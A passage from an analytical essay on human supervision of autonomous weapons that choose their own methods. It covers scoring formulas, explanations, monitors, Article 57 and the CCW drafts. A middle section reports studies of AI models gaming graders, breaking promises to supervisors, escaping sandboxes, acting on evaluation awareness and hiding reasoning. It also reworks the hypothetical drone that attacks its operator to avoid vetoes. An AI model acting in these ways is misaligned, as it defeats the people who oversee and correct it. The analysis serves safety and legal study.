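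The more recent experiments described above all asked people to give an answer or choose an action, so none tested what happens when an attack goes ahead unless somebody objects. If having to consent does make people more careful, these experiments overstate how well people would supervise with only a veto.

### From a single target to a whole plan

Someone who checks a target can look for particular features, such as the shape of a wing. A plan has no such list of features, so to judge the bait plan, the operator has to predict how the battery will respond and where the debris will fall. This makes the operator more like Holbrook's participants, who couldn't check the robot's advice, than like the cadets, who had a guide.

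The operator also starts without an answer of their own. In the aircraft experiments, people had made up their minds before the advice arrived. Nobody supervising the radar mission will have worked out their own plan for four aircraft, and the software may be offering the best of 590,490 possibilities, nearly all of which the operator has never seen. War on the Rocks distinguishes this problem, in which the software determines which alternatives people see, from automation bias, in which people can see the alternatives but give them too little weight.

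The caution that Israeli personnel showed might not carry over either. They were most reluctant to follow the AI when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, so their caution depended on knowing about the damage. If the software lists the shed as empty, the operator sees a strike with unusually low expected collateral damage and has little reason to doubt it.

A plan gives an operator more chances to notice an error. If a bad plan contains four clues, and the operator has an independent 30% chance of noticing each, the operator will notice at least one 76% of the time. But in the attack on the shed there may be only one clue, a power line running to the clinic, and it may not be on the screen. A plan with more steps also contains more things that look odd but are harmless, and an operator who stops the mission for each of them will soon learn not to stop for oddities.

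Designers could have a second planner, with a different scoring formula, produce a rival plan for the operator to compare with the first. If the rival plan hit the radar truck directly, the operator might ask why the first plan targeted a shed. This would help only if the two planners weren't missing the same information. If neither had a map of the town's power lines, both could easily choose the shed, and the match would make the operator more confident in the mistake.

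## Can the operator foresee and understand the methods the weapon will choose?

An operator who knew at 04:40 that the software might attack the generator shed could find out then what else the shed powers. Otherwise, the operator has about a minute to work that out at 05:34. Supervision therefore depends a good deal on how much people can know about a weapon's methods before it chooses them, and on how quickly they can understand a choice they didn't expect.

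*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines predictability and understandability. Predictability is how well people can say in advance what a system will do in given conditions, and understandability is how well they can tell what it is doing and why. Diplomats often ask for both, but UNIDIR wrote in *Mystery Machines*, its announcement of the study, that nobody had made clear how to measure or enforce an appropriate level of either.

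### One without the other

A trained model that recognizes radars can be predictable without being understandable. If it has identified radars correctly in thousands of varied trials, its users can reasonably expect it to do so again in similar conditions, even if nobody knows which features of the image it relies on.

A weapon can also be understandable without being predictable. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, quotes Holland Michel's example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels by itself. Even if its engineers understood every line of its code, they wouldn't know what was in the tunnels, so they couldn't say exactly what the drone would do there. Holland Michel calls this operational unpredictability and thinks every autonomous system has some. The Harpy has it too, even though its rules are simple, because its user doesn't know which radar will switch on.

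A weapon that chooses its own methods is harder to predict. People often can't tell how a search-based planner will respond to a situation until they run the software on that situation. Running a trained model that makes plans shows them how it responds but not why.

Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, explain that a weapon's predictability and understandability both depend on its surroundings and on the person trying to understand it, and that there is no universal way to measure either quality. The four aircraft in the radar mission would be more predictable over empty sea than beside a harbour town, and the engineer who wrote their scoring formula would understand them better than an operator with two weeks' training.

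Predictability matters most before launch, when a commander is deciding whether to use the weapon. Understandability matters more once the weapon has done something surprising, because the operator then has to decide whether the action was a fault or a good idea. The 2026 paper *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* adds that opaque software is much less dangerous when it only advises. If it misidentifies an object, a person can still catch the mistake before anything happens. In a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, the same mistake can lead straight to an attack.

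### Two plans and their scores

Suppose the planner has two options left. Striking the radar's antenna has a 0.80 chance of disabling the radar. Blowing up the generator shed has a 0.90 chance, because the shed can't move and is unguarded. If the formula scores plans only on their chance of success, the planner will choose the shed and the clinic will lose its power.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, a 2025 study of language models in military decisions, uses the term "predictability problem" for the difficulty of anticipating what AI systems will do even when they work as designed. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that a system may develop sub-goals that serve its main objective but conflict with human values. Cutting the shed's power is a sub-goal of this kind, and it involves no malfunction.

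Engineers can add a penalty for harming civilians:

Score = chance of success − penalty × chance of cutting off the clinic

Suppose attacking the shed would certainly cut off the clinic and attacking the antenna never would. The shed scores 0.90 minus the penalty, and the antenna scores 0.80. Any penalty above 0.10 therefore switches the weapon's choice from the shed to the antenna. With a penalty of 0.15, for example, the shed scores 0.75.

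But if fog lowers the antenna plan's chance of success to 0.70, the software will choose the shed again. An operator who had watched it choose the antenna on ten clear nights would reasonably expect the same on the foggy eleventh, and would be wrong. An operator who knew the formula could have worked out that the software would switch once the antenna's chance fell below 0.75. Understanding a weapon can therefore help people predict what it will do in unfamiliar conditions.

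A much larger penalty would keep the software away from the shed in fog, as long as its data showed that the clinic might depend on the shed. If the data gave only a 5% chance of that, the penalty would have to be above 2 to reverse the original choice. If the software's map didn't show the connection, no penalty would be large enough.

Very large penalties can cause a different problem by keeping the aircraft from attacking at all. Suppose the attack on the antenna has a 5% chance of damaging an overhead line to the clinic. With a penalty of 20, the attack would score 0.80 − 20 × 0.05 = −0.20. Doing nothing scores zero, so the aircraft would stay away from the radar.

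### What the screen would have to show

When the software switches to the shed, a simple screen might report a new target, a success rate of 90% instead of 80%, one attack, inside the area and on time. All of this would be true, and all of it would make the plan look better. To notice the problem, the operator would need something more like this:

| | Strike the antenna | Blow up the shed |
|---|---|---|
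| Object hit | Radar truck | Generator shed |
| Chance of disabling the radar | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Who else depends on it | Nobody | The town's clinic |
| Source of that information | Commander's intelligence | Two-year-old map of power lines |
| Score with no penalty | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Score with a penalty of 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The row showing who else depends on the object matters most, but a planner that scores only success doesn't need that information, so someone would have to insist on including it when designing the weapon. The screen should also distinguish "no other users" from "no data on other users", because an operator in a hurry could easily assume that a blank space means there are no other users.

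Showing the rejected plan also helps, because the operator can see that not attacking the shed lowers the chance of success by only ten percentage points. If the screen showed only the attack on the shed, the operator might think that a veto meant giving up on the radar.

The operator doesn't need to be a programmer to do any of this. A speaker for Article 36 similarly said that commanders need to know what falls within a weapon's target profile, including objects nobody intends to hit, and what effects the weapon will have. But a weapon that chooses its own intermediate targets may hit things that no target profile describes, so its commander also needs to know what it might attack to reach its goal.

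### Software that finds unexpected means

The agents in the following experiments are software that plays games, writes code or does tasks on computers. None of them is a weapon, but the experiments show how often software pursuing a goal finds methods its makers didn't intend.

The classic example of an unforeseen method comes from a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker and colleagues put teams of simulated hiders and seekers in a small world with movable boxes and ramps. They rewarded the agents for hiding or finding, but not for using objects. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders had learned to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, so the hiders began locking the ramps away. The seekers then used a ramp to get on top of a box and "surfed" it to the shelter. The simulation's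 physics allowed this, but the researchers hadn't expected it.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites this experiment to argue that weapons may also exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee. That is plausible, but the agents needed hundreds of millions of rounds in which failure did no harm. If a weapon's software learned the same way, it would learn mostly in a simulator before launch, where engineers could see the odd tactics first. They might still miss a tactic that looked like a success, as they would if they tested the attack on the shed on a range without a clinic.

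Newer work examines what a model has learned to aim for. In training, an automatic grader scores what the model does, and the model may learn to please the grader instead of doing what its developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught one copy of each version that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and taught another copy the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

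The later version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

Test results are an unreliable guide to how a system will behave later, because different goals can produce the same results. Højmark and colleagues explain that a model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues the intended goal behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. A weapon's software could pass every test for either reason. The difference would show only where the scoring differed from what the commander wanted, which might happen when the weapon is used in a real town.

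Researchers also test whether agents use means that nobody gave them. Agents often work in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and placed something useful just outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models.

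*Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 misused what it found in 25.8% of tests, while the newest models did so in 0.6% to 1.6%. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, the version in between. According to the report, Anthropic hasn't fully established why the rate fell and warns against reading these figures as real-world risks. The models ran without the safeguards that come with Anthropic's products.

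The newest models may also behave better partly because they recognize tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in a separate set of Anthropic's audits, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic has published little about how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

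Two other investigations show how much the rate depends on the situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an automated search of about 481 million of the company's own transcripts, which found the four cases of unauthorized access that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model little reason or opportunity to go beyond its limits.

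A weapon with a difficult goal, a deadline and obstacles seems more like the hacking exercise than the average transcript. These results show that better training can sharply reduce the use of unauthorized means, and that a low average can hide a much higher rate in the situations that matter most, though they don't give a failure rate for any weapon.

### The drone that turned on its operator

The best-known story about a weapon choosing an unexpected method describes a simulation that never took place. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying its targets. In his account, the drone killed its operator when the operator stopped it from attacking. After its trainers penalized it for that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to give it orders.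 Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* reproduces Hamilton's words.

An Air Force spokesperson told The War Zone that the scenario was "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the Air Force had not tested any weaponized AI in this way, real or simulated. He still called the result "a plausible outcome", according to the Royal Aeronautical Society's correction, reprinted in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023).

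A thought experiment can't show how likely something is, but its logic is easy to check. Suppose the software scores one point for each successful attack, 80% of the attacks that go ahead succeed, and the operator vetoes one attack in four. The software's expected score per proposed attack is 0.75 × 0.80, or 0.60. If it could prevent the vetoes, its expected score would rise to 0.80.

The software would choose to do this only if its permitted targets included the operator or the tower, its model of the world included how the veto works, and its formula counted a vetoed attack as a failure. Taking away points for killing the operator would not protect the tower, but the earlier rule against attacking anything except the final target would protect both.

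Designers could also leave vetoed missions out of the score. The average would then be 0.80 with or without the veto, so the software would gain nothing by preventing a veto. But it might then raise its average by provoking vetoes on missions it was likely to fail.

### When a surprise is harmless

Wood thinks critics demand too much predictability, since nobody can say exactly what a group of soldiers will do in an unfamiliar tunnel either. He thinks people need to know how a weapon will respond to what it encounters, and that for a simple weapon this can be enough for responsible use, even if they can't explain each decision.

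A weapon's hardware and software also limit what it can do, and therefore how unpredictable it can be, as Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues point out in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They would judge predictability together with the likely harm, so a very unpredictable weapon, or part of one, might be acceptable if its effects were negligible. For example, if the four aircraft can take any of 59,049 routes across empty sea, the commander has little reason to care which one they choose.

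Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, applies similar reasoning to future weapons that learn, and accepts that they will find solutions that are hard to anticipate and hard to explain afterwards. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned the board game Go by playing against itself and far surpassed human players without studying their games. Hua still thinks that if people can reasonably predict that a weapon will act lawfully, they needn't control it during the mission, and that insisting on human approval could even lead to more civilian deaths. Hua would also require designers to make lawful results as predictable as they can, not just reasonably predictable.

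This argument works when people can limit a weapon's effects without knowing its methods. The size of the warheads limits the blast, and the number of aircraft limits the number of explosions. But *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* notes that "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure." Even a very small explosion at the shed could leave a clinic without power, because the harm spreads along a power line. Debris from a missile fired at the bait can also land well outside the area the aircraft searched.

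Defenders can also reply that weapons in service have much less freedom than research agents. Wood writes that most current autonomous weapons are munitions or systems for attacking equipment, that they follow clear targeting parameters, and that many contain no AI. Some experimental systems are harder to understand but may still be fairly safe. In DARPA trials, AI pilots outperformed humans in several aspects of simulated dogfights. Their decisions are probably opaque, but they are unlikely to mistake a clinic for an enemy aircraft.

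Spazian and colleagues add that greater intelligence doesn't by itself make a machine more autonomous, because people decide how much freedom to give it. A speaker at a Red Cross conference (*Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference*, 2024) said that autonomous weapons can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviours, and doubted that a focus on predictability would prevent many terrible outcomes.

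Still, armed forces are planning to delegate more. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside its fighters. DiNapoli quotes Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, as saying in 2022 that the pilot of the crewed aircraft would be "calling plays" and that the uncrewed ones would "do things that make sense tactically". That could mean choosing from a short list of manoeuvres that the pilot knows well, or inventing a plan as freely as in the radar mission. The operator would have a much better chance of foreseeing what the aircraft will do in the first case.

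### Whether an explanation is true, and whether it helps

Designers could have the weapon explain its choices. For the search-based planner, it is easy to produce a faithful explanation, meaning one that accurately describes how the software reached its decision. The software chose the shed because 0.90 is more than 0.80. But this explanation wouldn't help the operator notice the clinic.

Explanations of trained models are less likely to reflect how the model actually works. Some tools produce a heat map that marks the parts of an image that mattered most to the model's output. Wood describes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which the map explaining why a picture might show a Siberian husky looked almost the same as the map explaining why it might show a transverse flute. An operator who saw only the husky map might conclude that the model had relied on features specific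 to huskies.

Language models can explain themselves in ordinary English, which is easier to read but not necessarily more accurate. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a model's written reasoning often doesn't match its final action. In their targeted tests, two versions from the o3 training run reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, they acted on the grader's preferences without mentioning them in their reasoning.

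Engineers can check an explanation by changing the condition it cites. If the planner reports that it chose the shed because of fog, they can run it again with clear weather. If it still chooses the shed, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. Højmark and colleagues used the same logic when they gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs and compared their behaviour. A planner could run such a check during a mission, and the operator would learn from the result that the software will return to the antenna if the fog lifts.

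Wood doubts that explanations will help operators much in combat. A short explanation may leave out the factor that matters, and a long one takes too long to read. If nobody is supervising the weapon, nobody reads the explanation until afterwards. He also worries that commanders will put poorly trained people in charge of a weapon because it seems to explain itself. He thinks explanations are mainly useful to engineers. He wants operators to train closely with a particular system until they can predict what it will do, much as soldiers learn to work with animals.

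That is good advice for a system whose behaviour stays the same. But an operator who had trained with the planner only on clear nights would be unprepared for its choice in fog, and an update could suddenly change its behaviour. Training shows the operator what the planner usually does, and a faithful explanation can alert them when it is about to do something else.

### Plan previews

A preview shows the weapon's planned actions but does not necessarily explain them. For a trained model, a preview may be more dependable than an explanation, because engineers can produce it by running the model in a simulator and recording what it does.

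A plan is hard to review before launch because it depends on what happens during the mission. If the radar mission had five decision points, and any of three things could happen at each, the plan would have 3⁵, or 243, versions, and no commander would read them all. Wood similarly objects that explanations given before launch would either list too many possibilities to be useful or leave out some that mattered.

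Software could sort the versions first. Suppose 230 of the 243 end with an attack on the radar truck, and the other 13 end with an attack on something else. The commander could look at only those 13 at 04:40, find the shed among their targets, and tell the software not to attack it. The commander would then have almost an hour, instead of a minute, to ask about the clinic.

A preview like this is only as reliable as its simulation. If the simulation leaves out fog, the attack on the shed may not appear in any version. The preview must also use the same software that will fly the mission. If the planner makes random choices, a single preview shows only one of its possible actions. Once the weapon meets a situation that the 243 versions didn't cover, the operator is again relying on the screen.

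### Machine monitors

A separate monitor, like Arkin's ethical governor, could check each action before the weapon carries it out. It would work much faster than a person, and if it were on board the aircraft, jamming the link wouldn't stop it. Anthropic uses a similar monitor, auto mode, to check its agents' actions. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) reports that auto mode blocked 96% to 100% of the misuse cases in offline replays.

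Clear instructions also helped. Yang reports that the models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when Anthropic described the sandbox and its limits and told them to stop and report if they lacked permission. Misuse fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the five other models tested when Anthropic combined these instructions with the monitor and a way to report weaknesses.

A weapon would be harder to monitor. An agent that uses a password without permission breaks a rule that another program can check. The attack on the shed breaks none of the limits set before launch, so a monitor that checked only those limits would approve it. To catch the problem, the monitor would need the map of power lines that the planner lacked, or a rule requiring a person to review any target not named in the order.

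The monitor might also raise many false alarms. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 changes of plan are harmful, and the monitor catches 96% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The operator would have about 59 alerts to review instead of 1,000 changes, and could spend more time on each. But about five in six alerts would be false, which could teach the operator to dismiss them, and the operator would never see the harmful changes that the monitor missed.

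## What the law requires, who answers, and what states have agreed

Suppose the aircraft destroy the generator shed and the clinic loses power. Perhaps an operator had a minute to stop the attack and didn't, or the commander launched the aircraft with nobody watching. Whether either broke the law depends largely on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that also requires states to review new weapons.

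### What Article 57 asks of an attacker

Article 57 begins with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations. It then gives specific duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military, take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods of attack, and refrain from attacks they expect to cause excessive civilian harm. If it becomes apparent that a target isn't military, or that the harm would be excessive, the attack has to stop.

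The treaty therefore treats the choice of methods as something people do. A commander who lets software choose between the radar's antenna and the shed hands over part of a decision that Article 57 regulates. Defenders of the practice can reply that the commander still made the choice by picking this software for this mission. That reply is good if the commander knows that the software's scoring formula counts only the chance of success, and weak otherwise.

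Another part of the article applies even more directly. If attackers can choose between military targets that offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. In the earlier example, striking the antenna was only ten percentage points less likely to disable the radar than blowing up the shed. The treaty doesn't say how close two options must be to count as similar, but a lawyer could easily argue that these are close enough. If so, choosing the shed would be unlawful, but a planner that scores only success would always choose it.

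The United States, Israel and Türkiye haven't joined the protocol. The ICRC regards the protocol's main rules on precautions as customary law, which binds every state. Türkiye disputes some of this. Its delegate said on 4 September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, that accepting the CCW experts' report didn't mean accepting every "must" in it as settled customary law.

### Whether somebody must be able to stop the attack

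The duty to stop comes closest to a legal requirement for an override. Article 57 says that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" in those circumstances, but it doesn't say who must do it.

Norway holds that the duty of constant care continues after launch. At the CCW experts' last session, from 31 August to 4 September, its delegate objected to a draft sentence that seemed to treat a decision before activation as enough. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, the delegate said that such a decision might sometimes be enough, but that constant care requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. They must therefore be able to act on what they decide. Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. If care were enough, a commander who had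 been diligent before launch would have complied with the rule whatever the weapon then did.

Norway added that this didn't mean constant direct control. If the law requires a judgment at a particular moment, people must be able to apply that judgment to the weapon at that moment. This requirement adds almost nothing for a missile that flies for one minute, but it comes close to requiring supervision for an 80-minute search beside a town, because nobody knows in advance when two ambulances will pull up.

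Israel, Singapore and Finland thought people could do much more of this work beforehand. Israel's delegate said people can exercise judgment through a system's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it, without supervising it continuously. Singapore's delegate pointed out that an attack's legality depends on the effects people expected and doesn't require perfect prediction, and that an air-defence crew with only seconds to act couldn't intervene meaningfully. Finland's delegate observed that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call it back, and argued that onboard software can still abort an attack then.

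Finland's argument fits the wording of Article 57, which doesn't specify who must cancel an attack and so may allow a machine to do it. Automatic cancellation would protect the ambulances if the software could recognize them, but not the clinic, because software with no data about the power line would have no basis for aborting.

The ICRC took a position between the two camps. It told the session that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself. A missile that nobody can recall could meet this standard, but the standard is hard to meet with a weapon that may choose a method with effects nobody considered.

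Relying on planning alone also leaves a loophole. The duty to stop arises only when a problem becomes apparent, so a commander can largely avoid it by arranging not to monitor the attack. The duties of verification and constant care partly close this loophole, because they require attackers to gather information when feasible. If the aircraft have a working radio and somebody is free to watch, leaving the radio off does not seem to count as doing everything feasible. A commander who turns it off because the enemy can trace its signals has a better argument.

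So existing law probably doesn't require that a person be able to stop every weapon, since that would make artillery shells illegal. But it does seem to require people to keep that ability where they feasibly can. In the same debate, the United States similarly proposed that people be able, where feasible, to redirect a weapon, call off its attack, or watch it and step in. It is unclear whether an army may make intervention infeasible by buying a weapon with no radio. The ICRC's view is that the commander may have to use a different weapon, but that helps only if the army has one.

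### When nobody seems to be responsible

Even if the attack on the shed was unlawful, it may be hard to say who should answer for it. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that sufficiently autonomous weapons would leave nobody we could fairly blame. In his view, a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it.

Sparrow considered three candidates for responsibility. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could choose badly, and they can't control what it does after it has learned from experience. The commanding officer ordered the mission but didn't choose the target, and blaming the officer becomes less fair as the machine's choices become more its own. Punishing the machine makes no sense if it can't suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for anyone to fully control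 them but can't bear full responsibility. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

The usual reply is that people can be held responsible for the risks they take. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park is responsible for the bite, even though the dog chose whom to bite. Likewise, a commander who launches a planner known to attack power supplies can be held responsible for what it hits. Sparrow accepted this for ordinary weapons that sometimes go astray, but thought that holding the commander responsible would become unfair at some level of autonomy.

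The reply seems right about a risk the commander knew of or should have known of. It helps less with a method that nobody had reason to expect. The commander may then have taken a reasonable risk that turned out badly, as in many accidents, and there may be no wrongdoer. Whether that is a gap in responsibility or bad luck depends on how hard people tried to discover what the planner would do.

Criminal responsibility is harder to establish than ordinary blame. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), a person normally commits a crime only with intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, the person must mean to cause it or be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have interpreted this awareness as virtual certainty, so knowing that a death might occur isn't enough.

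Suppose a commander knows that on each mission the planner has a 5% chance of destroying something civilians depend on. That is far below virtual certainty for a single mission, but over 100 missions the chance of at least one such attack is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. An army could be almost certain that its weapon will do this at least once, even though nobody who launches it is certain about their own mission. A prosecutor might try to charge whoever adopted the weapon for use on all 100 missions, but would still have to show that the harm was criminal and not just expected.

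Other courts have accepted a lower standard of fault. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. That standard would cover more commanders who knew about the risk and launched anyway, but not those who were unaware of it.

Command responsibility as it stands doesn't fill the gap either. Under this doctrine, commanders answer for crimes their subordinates commit, and a machine can't commit a crime because it has no criminal intent. If the software picks the shed and no human did anything criminal, the commander had no crime to prevent. The proposal to use the doctrine as a model for controlling machines would therefore require changing the law, for example by treating the weapon's unlawful attack as if a soldier had made it.

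The Rome Statute does not list failure to take feasible precautions as a war crime. Someone who attacks a shed without asking what it supplies could therefore breach Article 57 of Additional Protocol I without committing a crime that the ICC can try.

### The supervisor who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger, that a person with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organization behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

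One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Early accounts put much of the blame on them, although the panel was misleading.

A later case is less clear-cut because the human supervisor had some real control and deserved some blame. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone and could probably have avoided the crash by watching the road. They also blamed Uber's poor oversight of its drivers and its failure to deal with the complacency that automation encourages. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.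 Prosecutors brought no charges against Uber, which had designed the driver's job.

The operator of the radar mission could easily end up in the same position. The log would record that the new target appeared at 05:34, that the link worked, and that the operator had a minute to press the stop button. It wouldn't record that the clinic was missing from the screen, or that the operator was watching three other aircraft. An override can therefore make accountability worse, since investigators would otherwise have to start with the commander and the engineers.

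A fairer investigation would establish which of the steps needed for a successful veto the operator could have taken. An operator who saw that the shed supplied a clinic, had time to object and chose not to should answer for that choice. If the operator never received the information, the responsibility lies with whoever designed the screen or decided that a map of the power lines was unnecessary.

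Sparrow is concerned with who deserves the blame for an attack and Elish with who gets it, and both can be right about the same attack. If nobody clearly deserves the blame, an organization under pressure to punish somebody may well choose the operator.

### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had no link to an operator, so there was no supervisor to blame. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thought the way the drone chose its target made it hard to say who is liable.

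Responsibility may be easier to assign in this case. Deliberately directing an attack at civilian objects is a war crime under the Rome Statute, even if the weapon misses. If the people who sent the drone to a petrol station knew the station was civilian, it makes no difference that the software was going to choose a propane tank there, or that the drone failed to get around a building, because those people had already decided on the attack.

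They might argue that the station was supplying Russia's enemy with fuel and was therefore a military target. A prosecutor would then need to show that they knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. The software could be useful evidence, because the objects developers train it to find show what they were preparing it to attack. It wouldn't be conclusive, though, since an army could also train a drone to find fuel tanks at a military depot.

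Command responsibility could also apply here in the ordinary way. If the people who launched the drone committed a crime, their superiors could be liable for it too.

Sparrow's gap would be much wider if the operators had ordered the drone to attack a nearby barracks and its software had selected the petrol station on the way as a target. No person would then have chosen a civilian target, and the intent that Article 30 requires might be missing altogether. The two cases differ in how much choice of methods the drone had.

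In practice, the main obstacles are identifying and arresting suspects. A drone without a link leaves few records to identify them by. Ukraine joined the ICC in 2025, so the court can try crimes committed there, but Russia isn't a member and doesn't hand over suspects.

### What the state owes

A common reply is that the state remains responsible whatever the machine chose. Additional Protocol I makes each party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. Nobody has to prove that a particular soldier intended the harm. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS says that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines".

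States sometimes pay even when nobody goes to prison. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. It also paid $4.5 million to the victims of the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and their families, and $28 million for damage to the building.

But those payments depended on a government willing to make them. A register set up through the Council of Europe in 2023 records claims against Russia for damage from its invasion of Ukraine, but recording a claim doesn't make Russia pay it. Compensation also comes from taxpayers, so it gives the officer choosing the weapon's settings less reason to be careful than the prospect of a trial would.

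A more basic problem is that a state owes compensation only for violations, not for every accident. If the commander took all feasible precautions and nobody could have foreseen the attack on the shed, the state may not have violated Article 57. The clinic's patients would then have no legal claim, even though everyone agrees that the state answers for its weapons.

Under a 1972 space law convention, by contrast, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object causes on the ground, even if the state was careful. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars. The December draft contains no similar rule for autonomous weapons. Such a rule would make the army that benefits from an unpredictable planner pay for the unexpected damage it causes.

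Campaigners don't think state responsibility is enough. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. This claim is too strong for states, which can be held responsible for things they didn't control, but it is close to the truth for individuals.

### What survived in the text

The CCW experts spent three years trying to agree on how much control people must keep. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, repeatedly revised a working text. The United Nations' disarmament office lists drafts dated 18 December 2025 and 7 July 2026, a revision dated 3 September, and the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, which the group adopted on 4 September (UNODA, 2026).

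Two clauses matter most to a person supervising a weapon that chooses its own methods. One limits how far the weapon can change its mission parameters, and the other concerns switching it off.

| Version | Changing the mission parameters | Switching the weapon off |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | The system can't "significantly" modify them without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning | People can deactivate it "in a timely manner", and/or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself |
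| July draft, with changes the chair suggested during the session | The system can't "substantially" modify them unless a human executes or authorizes the change | People can deactivate or neutralize it in a timely manner |
| 3 September revision | "Material" replaces "substantially" | The chair announced no specific change |
| Report adopted on 4 September | The clause apparently survives as paragraph 36(d) | Deactivation or neutralization as far as feasible |

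The July draft had applied the limit on changes to a weapon "while active in an operational context". The chair then suggested deleting those words, which Denmark welcomed. Other delegations objected to the clause itself. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate humanitarian law, arguing that a system might lawfully update itself within limits people had set. China feared that the clause would imply constant human control, and the United States said it posed practical and legal problems.

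Belgium thought the clause was too weak because the weapon could propose a change to "a human" who worked for its manufacturer, and that person could approve it without taking part in the operation. Belgium's delegate asked for the words "a human operating the system".

Under Israel's wording, the aircraft in the radar mission could have moved their own search box over the town as long as they broke no other rule. The chair's wording would forbid this unless a person authorized it. Neither version clearly covers switching targets from a radar vehicle to a generator shed. The switch is surely a material change if the commander's parameters name a type of target, but if the order is simply to disable the radar by 06:00, the aircraft haven't changed the parameters.

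According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, the chair said that "substantially" was unhelpfully ambiguous and that "material" would be technically clearer. It isn't obvious that "material" is clearer. Moving a search box by 50 metres probably isn't material and moving it by three kilometres probably is, but people would have judged both moves the same way under "substantially" or "significantly".

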